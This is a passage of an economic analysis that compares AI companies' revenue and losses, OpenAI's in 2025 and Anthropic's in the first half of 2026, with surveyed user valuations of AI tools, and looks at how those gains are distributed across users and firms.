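| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $15 |
| Research and development | $19.2 billion | $21 |
| Sales and marketing | $5.7 billion | $6 |
| All other operating costs | $9.1 billion | $10 |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $23 |

Excluding research and development, costs exceeded revenue by only $1.7 billion, or about $2 per user. On these figures, investors were mainly paying to develop future models, and customers nearly covered the cost of the current service. The subsidy to current users would be larger if OpenAI recorded part of the cost of serving them as research.

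The operating loss is small beside the survey's estimate of users' surplus. Even if all $20.9 billion had benefited Americans, it would equal 18% of the $116 billion estimated for 2025. But Americans make up at most about an eighth of ChatGPT's users, and an eighth of the loss is less than $3 billion.

Some of the investors' money also went to OpenAI's suppliers. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue that year. To the extent that Microsoft or the makers of its data-centre chips charged a markup, investors were funding those companies' profits rather than a cheaper chatbot.

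An extra $2 a month from every user would have closed the gap for OpenAI, but many users would probably leave if charged it. The charge would be trivial for people who value AI at $100 a month, but on the survey's fitted curve, about a third of American users value all AI tools together at less than $2 a month.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show less dependence on investors. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of its financing instruments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and $3.45 billion in cash left over after investment. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in about $2 for each dollar it spent on computing, up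 from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

The adjusted profit leaves out staff pay in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders, so they still bear some of the cost of the service. If the whole $8.3 billion of remaining losses counts as support from investors, they covered about a third of Anthropic's costs, but if the adjusted profit is the better measure, customers covered all of its costs.

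Anthropic has also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, and it can't cancel about 70% of that amount, so those payments are a fixed cost. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will have spare capacity and a reason to sell it at any price above the cost of running it. Users would then gain at investors' expense. If demand is strong and customers find it hard to leave, investors could recover today's losses through higher prices later, which would offset part of users' current gains.

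### Which users gain most

The gains from AI tools are spread very unequally among users. On the fitted curve, the half of users who value the tools least receive about 1% of the total surplus.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of what it is worth to them. After allowing for other differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median payment people would accept to give up AI was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. It was $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work and $9.40 higher for men than for women. Older users also valued the tools more. The median was only $2.90 higher for people with a paid subscription.

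People with higher incomes and people in urban areas were more likely to refuse the money. Both differences became small and statistically insignificant after controlling for how people used AI. Richer and urban users therefore seem to gain more mainly because they use AI more, and more practice or better access could change that.

Benefits at work are harder to assign. If AI saves an employee five hours a week and she goes home early, she keeps the gain. If her employer gives her five more hours of work at the same pay, the firm gets most of the gain, and her answer to the survey would not include the firm's share.

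Firms also differ greatly in how much they spend on AI. More than half of the firms that Barrero and colleagues surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Average spending was $3,470 per employee in professional and business services and nearly $900 in manufacturing. High spending doesn't guarantee a high return, but a firm that hardly uses AI can't gain much from it directly. It may still gain as a customer if its accountants and lawyers use AI and charge less.
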